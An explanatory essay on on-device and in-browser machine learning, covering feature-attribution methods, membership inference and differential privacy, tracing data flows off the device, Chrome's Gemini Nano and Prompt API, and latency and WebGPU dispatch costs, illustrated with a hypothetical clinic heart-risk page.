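# On-device machine learning and explanation tools: privacy, speed and model confidentiality

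## What runs where, what an explanation is, and what can leak

On-device machine learning means running a trained model on the user's own phone or computer instead of on a company's server. A model here is a function that turns an input into an output. Its architecture determines the arithmetic it performs, and its weights are numbers set during training by fitting the function to past examples. Inference means running the trained model on a new input. In-browser inference is on-device inference run by a web page. Server inference requires the user to send the input to a machine that the service runs.

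Where inference happens decides who holds the user's data and who holds the model's weights. It also affects latency (the time from the user's request to a usable result) and model confidentiality (the owner's ability to stop others from copying the model's weights or behaviour). Many services also return an explanation, an additional output meant to show why the model gave its result. Explanations can contain information that the result alone does not.

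In a hypothetical example, a clinic's web page estimates a visitor's risk of heart disease from twelve questions about age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and similar factors. The page then shows the risk, say 25%, and a bar chart of the answers that raised it. A software company built the model using the records of 1,000 former patients of a hospital's cardiology department, and hosts it for the clinic.

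### One request, two routes

The table follows the visitor's request through both arrangements.

| Step | Server inference | In-browser inference |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads | The browser receives a form. The weights stay on the company's server. | The browser receives the form, the model file and the software to run it. |
| The visitor types | The device holds the twelve answers. | The device holds the twelve answers. |
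| The visitor asks for the estimate | The browser sends the answers, and the server now has a copy. | The answers stay where they are. |
| The model runs | The server holds input, weights and output together. | The device holds input, weights and output together. |
| The result appears | The server sends the output back, so both sides have it. | Only the device has it. |

Ordinary inference needs the input and the weights in the same place, so either the user sends their answers to the company or the company sends its weights to the user. Whichever side sends its data loses some control over it. In the right-hand column, the company has given its model to every visitor. Some devices can protect weights in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor designed to block access from the rest of the device, but users can access weights loaded by an ordinary web page.

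To run a model in the browser, developers build it in a framework and then load it into a runtime, a program that executes models inside the page. *WebAssembly and WebGPU enhancements for faster Web AI, part 1* (Eng, Gandluri and Beaufort) explains that every such runtime uses either the device's main processor, through JavaScript or WebAssembly (a compact code format that browsers execute at close to native speed), or the graphics chip, through WebGL or WebGPU. Small devices limit the size and type of model they can run, a drawback that *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) weighs against the gains in privacy and response time. A model with twelve inputs is unlikely to exceed those limits.

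Local inference removes the need to send the answers, but the same page can still contain code that sends them.

### Kinds of explanation

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, expresses an explanation as a function of the trained model f, the input x, and any extra resources R that the explaining method uses, such as a set of reference records. Because the explanation is computed from all three, someone who sees it may be able to recover part of any of them.

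The clinic's bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature (here, each answer) a score for its effect on the output. The simplest attribution is the input gradient:

score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the slope of the output as answer i changes slightly and the other eleven stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, where the features are pixels. They reasoned that a complicated function is roughly linear close to any one input, and that the coefficients of a linear function show which features matter.

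Slopes can mislead. Suppose the clinic's model adds risk for each daily cigarette up to twenty and then levels off. A visitor who smokes forty a day sits on the flat part, so the gradient for smoking is zero, although smoking has raised the score a good deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to repair this fault. The method starts from a neutral baseline input b, walks in a straight line to the visitor's input x, and adds up the slopes on the way:

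IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)) dα

Suppose smoking raises the risk by 12 percentage points over the first twenty cigarettes a day and no further after that. If the baseline is a non-smoker who is otherwise identical, the forty-a-day visitor now gets 12 points for smoking. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the gap between the visitor's risk and the baseline's. Someone has to choose the baseline, and choosing a different "neutral patient" changes the chart.

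Both of these methods need the model's gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only its outputs. It makes many altered copies z of the visitor's input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g to the results, giving more weight to the copies that lie closer to the original:

choose g to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

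Here π(z) is the closeness weight and Ω(g) is a complexity penalty that keeps the list of features short enough to read. The coefficients of g become the bars of the chart. The model g is a surrogate model, a second model trained to imitate the first, but in LIME it is meant to be accurate only near one input.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the answers in the set S are known. Then

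φᵢ = the average, over all orderings of the features, of v(the features before i, plus i) − v(the features before i)

For example, suppose the average risk is 10%. Learning only that the visitor smokes raises the expected risk to 14%, learning only about the high blood pressure raises it to 13%, and learning both raises it to 25%. If smoking comes first, it contributes 4 points and blood pressure contributes 11. If blood pressure comes first, it contributes 3 and smoking contributes 12. The averages are 8 points for smoking and 7 for blood pressure, which add up to the full 15-point rise. Twelve answers have 479,001,600 orderings, but these involve only 4,096 different sets S, and a weighted sum over the sets gives the same values.

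Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined this idea with several others, including LIME, in a framework called SHAP. They also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions in that framework with three properties they considered desirable. The way software computes v(S) matters for privacy, because it has to fill in the "unknown" answers, commonly by averaging over a sample of real records, which may come from the training data.

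People can disagree about how far the proof settles the choice of method. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, call the relevance of such axioms to feature attribution debatable. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, while the Shapley method splits it evenly. Both attributions are defensible, so a page that shows "which answers raised your score" is showing the result of one convention among several. The choice of convention also affects what an outsider can learn from the chart.

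A counterfactual explanation does without scores. It is a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently: "with a systolic blood pressure of 128 instead of 150, your result would have been below the referral threshold." To find one, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, hold the weights fixed and search over inputs c:

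minimise λ × (f(c) − t)² + d(x, c)

The target output is t, and d measures how far c has moved from the visitor's real answers. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data, because this distance tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features. A counterfactual describes changes that would alter the model's output, but those changes may not affect the heart. It also reveals an input close to the point where the model's decision changes, which is useful both to a patient and to somebody copying the model.

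Some tools explain by example instead. *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), lists nearest neighbours, prototypes and highly influential training examples among these explanations. If a clinic's page shows "patients like you" and those patients are real, the explanation consists of training records.

### Three things to protect

The clinic's page puts three things at risk, and they belong to different parties. The training records describe the 1,000 former cardiology patients, who may never have heard of the clinic. The explained record, which is the input the page produced an explanation for, belongs to today's visitor. The model belongs to the software company. A measure that protects one of these may not protect the others. For example, moving inference into the browser helps protect the visitor's record but exposes the company's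 model. The training records and the explained record can also overlap, since the visitor may be one of the 1,000 patients.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend naming three roles as well: the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject whom it concerns, and the adversary. If a nurse fills in the form for a patient and the patient's employer later finds the printout, those are three different people. (An outsider can come by an explanation in several other ways, including simply using the page.)

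The typical attack on the explained record is model inversion, which works backwards from outputs to the input that produced them, as the employer might try to do with the bar chart. The typical attack on the model is model extraction, which builds a copy either from the model's outputs or by recovering its weights. A copy with different weights that gives nearly the same answers may be all a competitor wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds that attackers often use extraction as a step towards other attacks.

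The basic attack against training records is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a person's record works out whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the attack to machine learning models. Shokri and colleagues point out that learning that a patient's record was used to train a disease model can reveal that the patient has the disease. For the clinic, it would reveal that a named person was once a cardiology patient. They distinguish this from what anyone can learn about people in general from a working model. If the model shows that smokers run a higher risk, an observer can apply that to every smoker, whether or not their records were in the training set, and no privacy measure could prevent this without making the model useless.

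The attack can work because training fits the model to its examples, so it often fits them a little better than it fits people outside the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker enters the target's twelve answers, compares the output with the target's actual outcome, and guesses that the target was in the training data if the match is unusually close.

### Counting an attacker's hits and errors

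Researchers score such guesses with a game, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines formally. A referee flips a coin to choose between a training record (a member) and a fresh record from the same population (a non-member), then gives the record to the attacker, who has to say which it is. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attacker correctly flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged by mistake.

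Suppose two attackers each examine the clinic's 1,000 training records and 1,000 records of other people.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Attacker B | 201 | 1 | 20.1% | 0.1% | 60% |

A and B have the same overall accuracy, but B is far more dangerous. Only one of the 202 names on B's list is wrong, compared with two in five on A's. The gap widens outside the laboratory, where members are rare. In a town of 100,000 people that includes the 1,000 patients, A would flag 40,200 people at the same rates, and 1.5% of them would be patients. B would flag 300, and 67% of them would be patients. An attack that confidently identifies a few people has breached their privacy, even if it does poorly on everyone else. Carlini and colleagues therefore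 argue for judging an attack by its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation releases. Let T be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. T is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

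Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S]

This means that swapping one patient's record for another's cannot make any outcome of training more than e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0 the record has no effect, so the model can learn nothing from anyone's data. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. A common looser version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures. The usual way to train a neural network under such a limit, according to Ferry and colleagues, is to cap each record's influence on every weight update and then add random noise.

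The inequality limits membership inference because "the attacker flags this person" is one of the outcomes it covers. The true-positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, on average over training runs. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can find more than about 0.27% of the members. Attacker B's 20.1% would require an ε of at least 5.3.

The label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. NIST cites the 2020 US census release, which used ε = 19.61. At that value, including one person's data could change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 300 million, so the worst-case guarantee rules out almost nothing. Actual leakage may be much smaller than the bound allows, and NIST recommends measuring it by attacking the trained model.

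The guarantee still holds after any later processing that does not use the training data again. A chart computed from differentially private weights and the visitor's own answers reveals no more about the 1,000 patients than the weights do. A SHAP chart that averages over real patient records does use the data again, so the guarantee does not cover it. Private training also does not prevent others from copying the company's model through extraction, and it does not protect the visitor's answers, because they arrive after training has ended.

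## Tracing what leaves the device

Differential privacy does not cover the visitor's twelve answers, so their privacy depends on whether the page sends them to the company. Checking this requires listing every data flow in the design, including those unrelated to the model.

### The flows with server inference

The list should record what each flow contains, what triggers it, who receives it, what could link it to a person, and how long the recipient keeps it.

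With server inference, the input is the most obvious data to leave the device. Encryption protects the twelve answers in transit, but an ordinary server has to read them to run the model. (Sealed servers, discussed later, are an attempt to change that.) Every request also carries an IP address and usually a description of the browser, and a cookie or a clinic login can link "a smoker of 58 with high blood pressure" to a named patient.

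The server then makes copies. Most web servers keep an access log of every web address that a browser requests. HTML forms put their contents into that address by default, so the log would record all twelve answers unless the developer changed that setting. Error logs may hold the input that caused an error, and backups, the hosting provider and any analytics service may hold further copies. Each copy needs its own retention period on the list, because answers deleted from the logs after 30 days can remain in backups for a year.

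### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, cannot read encrypted messages but can see how large they are and when they travel. The clinic's page returns one number and a chart in a single short reply, which gives away little beyond the visit itself. A chatbot gives away more. Its server usually streams the reply a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the encryption that websites use preserves size:

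size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a conversation from these sizes and timings alone. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal. They put each phrasing to a chatbot 100 times, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20, repeating the exercise for 28 commercial models.

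For many of the models, the classifiers distinguished conversations about money laundering from unrelated ones almost perfectly. McDonald and Bar Or then projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimate that an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The leak is real, but the projection is less reliable than it looks. When the eavesdropper aims to catch 10% of the target conversations, the share of flagged conversations that really are about money laundering is 100% for some models and 4% or less for all the others. A single false alarm in testing can produce that drop, because one mistake in 2,500 unrelated questions scales up to four in 10,000, compared with an average of 0.1 correct hits. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative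 reading.

They also tried three defences on GPT-4o mini: padding each message with random text, sending tokens in batches, and injecting dummy messages. Each lowered the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect, by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points from about 98%. They still think padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after the measurements. Some other providers declined to, and some never replied.

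Local inference avoids this leak because there is no reply to stream. An eavesdropper still sees the device contact the clinic's site and download a model. If the clinic offers separate models for heart disease and diabetes, the eavesdropper may be able to tell from the file size which one the visitor wanted.

### The same list with local inference

Local inference works without sending the answers anywhere. But the page's own script still passes them to the model and receives the output to draw the chart, so one more line of code would send both the answers and the output to the company.

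| Flow | Server inference | In-browser inference |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve answers | The browser has to send them. | The script has no need to send them, but can. |
| The risk and the chart | The server has them first. | They stay on the device unless the script sends them. |
| IP address, browser type, time | They go with the page request and again with the answers. | They go with the page request and any separate model download. |
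| Cookie or login | It can tie the answers to a name. | It can tie the visit to a name. |
| Server logs and backups | They may hold answers and results. | They hold the visit, and anything the script uploads. |
| Usage reports | They may describe what the visitor did on the page. | The same. |
| Crash reports | The server's reports may hold the answers. | The page's or browser's reports may hold the answers. |
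| Model download | None. | It shows which model and version the device requested. |
| Fallback | Does not arise. | The script may send the answers to a server if the model fails to run. |

Usage reports can reveal health data without the developer realizing it. For example, a developer may count clicks on a "book a cardiology appointment" button. If the page shows that button only to people above the referral threshold, each click reveals that the visitor's result was above it. Crash reports can also expose health data unintentionally, because developers often record the input that triggered a fault to help reproduce it.

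Fallback to a server is easy to miss because it happens only on some devices. If a visitor's old phone cannot run the model, the page may send the answers to a server without telling the visitor. A developer who tests on a new laptop will not see this upload. To keep the promise that answers stay on the device, the page has to ask the visitor before sending them, or offer no estimate.

### Computing locally, then uploading

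Even a small upload can matter. Two studies of social media apps show how much a phone can infer before its owner posts anything. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered the Android versions of TikTok and Instagram and intercepted the outputs of the apps' vision models. TikTok's model ran whenever the camera was open, even with no filter selected. It detected faces in the live picture and estimated each person's age and sex. Instagram's model ran when the user chose a photo for a Reel (a short video post) or recorded one, before posting. It scored the picture for 512 concepts, including "child", "beard" and "nudity", and the app selected the ten highest scores for further processing.

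West and colleagues showed TikTok's camera about 45,000 photographs of faces, and the model's median age estimate for children aged two or under was 13. Such errors can affect how an app treats someone.

Neither study shows that the apps uploaded these results. West and colleagues traced TikTok's results as far as an encrypted file on the phone. In a follow-up, *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) write that they do not know where the outputs go or what they are for, and that they could not confidently match either model to anything in the companies' privacy policies. The studies do show that a photo can stay on the phone while a description of it becomes available to send. All 512 scores would fit into about two kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the photo's size, and an age and a sex need only a few bytes.

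The follow-up also asked 21 users what they thought of the models. Of the eleven who commented on local processing, five said it would change their attitude and six said it would not. One participant found it "a little less malicious". Another did not believe that the data stayed on the phone, and said a statement from the company would not help. That scepticism is reasonable as long as users have no way to check where their data goes.

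Google's *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes a feature that analyses web pages on the user's computer and then uploads the results. When a page behaves in ways typical of a scam, for example by locking the keyboard, Chrome uses Gemini Nano, a small on-device language model, to extract signals from the page's contents, such as the page's purpose. Chrome then sends those signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which decides whether to show a warning.

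Google has good reasons for this design. Bawa and colleagues say that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for Google's crawlers to find it, and that some sites show crawlers a harmless version. Chrome sends the signals only for users who have opted in to Enhanced Protection. For those users, the model's output leaves the device, so the statement "the model runs on your device" is true but incomplete.

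### The Prompt API

Chrome also lets websites use Gemini Nano through a JavaScript interface called the Prompt API. The clinic could use it to turn the bar chart into a paragraph of plain English. The page's script would write a prompt containing the visitor's results, pass it to the browser's model and get the paragraph back. The clinic would not have to supply a language model or pay for a server to run one.

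The privacy of this arrangement depends on both the browser and the website. According to Google's proposal, the model has no access to the user's local data and does not train on it. The specification also forbids the browser to retain prompts. But the API offers no protection from the website itself, because the script that wrote the prompt can send both the prompt and the reply wherever the page's security settings allow.

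In 2025 Google asked the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which reviews proposed web features, to look at the design. The record of that review, W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), shows that the reviewers doubted "local" processing would stay local, because some systems already pass difficult prompts to a server. They also asked how anyone would enforce the ban on keeping data. The API's editor at Google replied that a browser complies by not retaining the data, and that two passages the reviewers had quoted did not exist. The group apologised and withdrew its review the next day.

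The withdrawal leaves open where the model runs. The editor confirmed that a page can use a model through the API without knowing where it runs, and that the tentative plan was to keep this information from the page. One group member suggested that a browser might process prompts on a server while the local model was still downloading. Another proposed allowing server processing if it had the same privacy properties as local processing. Chrome's version runs locally, but a clinic that promises "your results never leave this device" based on the API alone is relying on each browser's implementation, which the clinic's own script cannot check.

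### Chrome's 4 GB model and the missing words

In spring 2026, many Chrome users learned about Gemini Nano by finding it on their disks. Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher, documented the installation on 4 May in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post on his blog That Privacy Guy. He had created a fresh Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated audit of websites, and nobody had typed or clicked anything in it. The operating system's own log of file changes recorded that Chrome created a folder for the model on 24 April and moved the finished weights file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome had also recorded the machine's graphics memory and given it a performance grade, and Hanff believes this is how it decided whether the machine qualified. Windows users had reported that Chrome downloaded the file again after they deleted it.

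Engadget, in *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, found the file where Hanff said it would be and agreed that Chrome never asks before installing it. Google told Engadget that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024, and that the model powers scam detection and developer tools "without sending your data to the cloud". Google also said that the model uninstalls itself when a device runs low on resources, and that in February the company had begun rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads. Android Authority reported in May that not all users had the setting yet.

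Hanff argues that the installation broke EU law, which requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. This serious complaint concerns what arrives on the device. His evidence of the installation is strong, but it does not show that anything users typed into the local model left their computers.

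Hanff has a better case about data flows with "AI Mode", a button that Chrome 147 displayed in the address bar. He says queries typed there go to Google's servers and never use the local model. A user who had heard about the 4 GB file could easily assume that the local model handles them. A browser can use both a local model and a server model, so a list of data flows has to cover each feature separately.

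A few days later, Reddit users noticed a change in how Chrome's settings described on-device AI. The description in Chrome 147 said that the models ran on the device "without sending your data to Google servers", but Chrome 148 omitted those words. heise online, in *Chrome*, confirmed the change on a Mac and suggested that Google might want to supplement the local model with models on its servers, or might be preparing for the Prompt API. On That Privacy Guy, Hanff suggested that the promise had been false, that it was about to become false, or that Google's lawyers no longer wanted to defend it.

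Google replied that processing still stays on the device and pointed out that a website using the Prompt API sees the inputs and outputs. This is a fair reason to change the text. If the website belongs to Google, for example, what a visitor gives the local model can reach a Google server even though the model still runs on the device.

A milder version of Hanff's first explanation also has some merit. The settings text named scam detection as an example of a local feature, but Google had announced a year earlier that scam detection sends the model's signals to Safe Browsing for users with Enhanced Protection. Readers of the old text would not have guessed this, so the sentence could mislead them about the feature even if it was true of the model. Deleting it removed the inaccuracy but left users with less information. Google could instead have added a sentence explaining what Chrome sends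 and for which users.

Google has since revised its help page. Kerns (2026) reports in *Here's how much storage Chrome needs to install local AI models* that Chrome downloads the model only if the computer has about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered connection and sufficient performance. The model then takes up about 4 GB. Deleting the files does not prevent Chrome from downloading them again, but the switch in the settings does. These requirements also matter to developers because visitors with full disks will not have the model, and a page that silently falls back to a server would send those visitors' data there.

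Any secure website can use the model without a consent prompt, a usage indicator or a rate limit, according to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*. In October, Hanff (2026) wrote that around 30 of 100 leading English-language content sites were using Chrome's AI interface for Google advertising, fingerprinting or both. Fingerprinting, which means recognising a device by its combination of characteristics, is plausible here because checking whether the model is available reveals something about the device's hardware and free storage space. But Hanff made the claim in a short social media post without a method or a list of sites, so the figure needs confirmation.

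### Testing a "stays on the device" claim

Three tests, in combination, can catch most uploads. They work best with invented answers, chosen so that they are easy to recognise.

The browser's developer tools list the page's requests with their contents. A tester can fill in the clinic's form with an unusual value, such as a systolic blood pressure of 173, and search the requests for 173. The search may miss the value if a script encodes it, so the tester should also repeat the run with one answer changed and compare what the page sent. Differences beyond timestamps and random identifiers need an explanation. The tester should repeat these checks on a device that cannot run the model, to expose any fallback, and again after provoking an error.

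Developer tools do not show everything the browser sends on its own, such as Chrome's signals to Safe Browsing. An intercepting proxy, a program that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic as it passes, captures traffic from more of the device. Some apps do not work through a proxy, and then the tester sees only addresses, sizes and times. Any capture also misses uploads that happen when it is not running. If a page uploads the answers of 1% of visitors, chosen at random, ten clean runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. A tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

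A tester can check whether inference works offline by loading the page, switching off the network, filling in the form and asking for the estimate. If a result appears, the device can do the inference by itself, but the page may still use a server when it is online and keep the local model as a backup. The script can also save the answers in the browser's storage and send them once the connection returns, so the tester needs to keep capturing traffic after reconnecting, including after closing the page. A ten-minute capture would miss an app that waits to upload until the phone is charging overnight.

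**Check the content security policy.** This is a set of rules that a site sends with its page and the browser enforces, limiting which addresses the page may contact. Anyone can read it in the developer tools. A strict policy for the clinic might be:

`default-src 'none'; script-src 'sha256-…'; style-src 'sha256-…'; form-action 'none'`

The first rule blocks connections, images and other resources by default. The next two allow only the script and styles whose digital fingerprints match, and the last stops the form from submitting its contents. Under this policy the page could not fetch the model as a separate file, but a model with twelve inputs is small enough to put inside the script. A larger model needs an exception for the address it comes from. Any address the page may contact can also receive data, because a script can add the answers to the web address it requests.

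Unlike the other two tests, the policy restricts what the page can do even when nobody is watching. But a script can still send the visitor to a new page whose address contains the answers, and in many browsers it can open a peer-to-peer connection, the kind video calls use. The policy does not restrict the browser itself, and browser extensions may be able to get around it. The company can also replace both the policy and the script the next time the page loads, so a pass applies only to the version tested. Phone apps have no equivalent that an outsider can read, so a tester has to rely on captures and disconnection, or take the app apart as West and colleagues did.

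## Measuring whether local inference is faster

A page that keeps the visitor's answers on the device saves the time needed to send them. In exchange, it has to deliver the model and run it on whatever processor the visitor owns. Two sums show which effect is larger:

server latency = upload size ÷ upload speed + round trip + queue + server computation + reply size ÷ download speed

local latency = local computation + (model size ÷ download speed + start-up) ÷ n

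The round trip is the time a tiny message takes to reach the server and come back. The queue is the time a request waits while the server handles other people's. Start-up is the time spent loading the weights and preparing the code to run them, and n is the number of requests that share the start-up and download times. Start-up usually recurs on every visit, but the download recurs only when the browser has discarded the file or the company has changed it, so a careful calculation uses a separate n for each.

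### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a page can classify either a 1 MB photo or a 200-byte text, the visitor's upload speed is 10 Mbit/s, the server has no queue, and the reply is tiny.

| | Upload | Round trip | Server computation | Server total | Local computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB photo | 800 ms | 50 ms | 20 ms | 870 ms | 150 ms |
| 200-byte text | 0.2 ms | 50 ms | 20 ms | about 70 ms | 150 ms |

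Local inference is much faster for the photo, and the server is faster for the text. But local inference also requires the visitor to download the model, and a 100 MB file takes 16 s at 50 Mbit/s. Each photo then saves 0.72 s, so the visitor needs to classify 23 photos to make up the download time (16 ÷ 0.72 = 22.2). A visitor who classifies two photos and leaves has lost time. A regular visitor also loses time if the company replaces the model every month and the visitor takes a year to classify 23 photos.

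Local inference's advantage for the photo also depends on the upload size. Many image classifiers shrink a picture to a few hundred pixels a side before using it. If the page does this before uploading and sends a 20 KB file, the upload takes 16 ms and the server total falls to 86 ms, which is faster than local inference. With these numbers, the two routes take the same time when the upload is 100 KB. A comparison that sends the server a full-size photo it does not need therefore overstates the benefit of local inference.

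The clinic's twelve answers are as small as the text, but its model is also tiny. Even an old phone should run it in well under a millisecond, and the model file adds little to the page. Local inference therefore saves almost all of the 70 ms, but few visitors would notice the difference. For a single estimate, the clinic has little reason to choose either route for its speed, although an explanation that needs thousands of model runs could change that.

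### Queues, and a test of the formulas

On a busy server the queue can outweigh everything else. Ng, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *To Offload or Not To Offload*, estimate it with a standard result from queueing theory. If requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the server handles them one at a time at a steady rate μ, then

average wait = ½ × (1 ÷ (μ − λ) − 1 ÷ μ)

A server that needs 20 ms per request can handle 50 requests a second. At 25 requests a second, the average wait in the queue is 10 ms, at 45 it is 90 ms, and at 49 it is 490 ms. Requests to a language model vary a lot in length, and the formula Ng and colleagues use for them gives waits twice as long. A phone handles one person's requests, so its queue is usually empty.

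Ng and colleagues tested their formulas with two small computers, NVIDIA's Jetson TX2 and the faster Jetson Orin Nano, and a nearby server. The link carried 5 Mbit/s, and the device made two requests a second on average. With MobileNetV2, a light image classifier, the Orin Nano beat the server at every clock speed, and the TX2 did so at its three highest. With InceptionV4, which needs about ten times as much arithmetic, the server was always faster. YOLOv8n needs even more arithmetic, but the Orin Nano was again faster at every clock speed, because using the server would have meant sending pictures with 4.6 times as many pixels as InceptionV4 takes. With a language model of about a billion parameters, whose input was a short text, the server finished up to 30 seconds sooner.

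The predicted latencies for the image models differed from the measured ones by 2.2% on average. This is a good result, but it is partly due to fitting, because Ng and colleagues chose one quantity, the number of requests a processor can effectively handle in parallel, to match measured response times. They also left out the signal's round-trip travel time, which is reasonable for a server in the same building but not for a distant data centre.

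### How a browser runs a model

Local computation time depends partly on whether the runtime uses the main processor, through WebAssembly, or the graphics chip, through WebGPU. With WebAssembly, the browser validates the code, translates it into machine code and confines it to its own block of memory. The runtime then runs the model's operations in order, most of which multiply weights by inputs and add the products. Newer instructions that handle several numbers at once speed up some of this work 1.5 to 3 times, according to Eng and colleagues. WebAssembly's original 32-bit addresses limited a program to 4 GB of memory, but 64-bit addresses have since lifted that limit.

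The graphics chip performs thousands of calculations at once, which suits large matrix multiplications. With WebGPU, the browser compiles a small program for each kind of operation. To run a program, the runtime records a command that specifies the program and the memory it should use, then submits the command to a queue. Each launch is called a dispatch. The chip works through the queue while the main processor does other work, but the runtime has to wait for the chip before it can read a result.

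Every dispatch adds a fixed delay because the browser cannot trust the page's commands. The chip also draws other websites and the rest of the screen, so a malicious command might expose or damage somebody else's data. The draft WebGPU standard (W3C, 2022) therefore requires browsers to validate every command strictly before it reaches the chip. Preparing, checking and submitting a command takes about as long for a thousand numbers as for a million.

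Small models therefore gain little from the graphics chip. *LensLapse* (2026), which describes a browser tool for inspecting language models, reports that on an Apple M1 Max the tool took about the same time with or without WebGPU for a model of 14 million parameters, but was more than twice as fast with WebGPU at 160 million. Eng and colleagues likewise recommend the main processor for many small text and audio tasks. The clinic's risk model is far smaller than any of these and does not need WebGPU.

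### The cost of a dispatch

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes hundreds of dispatches. In *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors* (2026), independent researcher Jędrzej Maczan measured how long one dispatch takes by submitting many operations in sequence, waiting once at the end, and dividing the total time by the number of operations. Timing a single operation would include the wait for the chip to report back, which a language model needs only once per token.

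The table gives some of his results in microseconds (millionths of a second). Dawn is the WebGPU software inside Chrome, run here outside the browser, and wgpu is an alternative written in Rust. Vulkan, Metal and Direct3D 12 are the lower-level interfaces that WebGPU uses to reach the chip on different operating systems.

| Software and hardware | Interface | One operation, timed alone | Each operation in a sequence |
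|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn, NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Vulkan | 497 | 24 |
| wgpu, NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Vulkan | 36 | 36 |
| wgpu, AMD integrated chip | Vulkan | 25 | 25 |
| wgpu, Apple M2 | Metal | 48 | 71 |
| Chrome, NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Vulkan | 2,071 | 33 |
| Chrome, Intel integrated chip | Direct3D 12 | 3,124 | 67 |
| Safari, Apple M2 | Metal | 248 | 32 |
| Firefox, Apple M2 | Metal | 103,490 | 1,039 |

Maczan's main finding is that a dispatch takes 24 to 36 microseconds on Vulkan and that naive timing overstates this about 20-fold. The 20-fold figure applies to Dawn. On the same graphics card, naive timing overstates the time about 63-fold in Chrome, while with wgpu on Vulkan it doesn't overstate it, so dividing by 20 is not a general correction for old benchmarks. Maczan also describes the Vulkan dispatch time as consistent across vendors, but the published Vulkan figures cover only NVIDIA and AMD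 chips.

The error is large enough to mislead a developer. Maczan's main test model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needs up to 876 dispatches per token. At 497 microseconds each, the dispatches would take 435 ms, but the first token arrived after 71 ms.

Each dispatch in Firefox took about a millisecond on all three machines that Maczan tried. He suspects a deliberate rate limit but did not check the source code. At that rate, even a version of the model with only 564 dispatches would take more than half a second per token. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect, with one model on an Apple M3 generating about 1 token a second in Firefox and 52 in Chrome.

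*Dispatch Overhead, Not Kernel Quality* (Maczan, 2026) is a shorter account of the work in the longer paper, which it cites, and not a replication. It reports the same dispatch overheads and the same before-and-after times to a tenth of a millisecond, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

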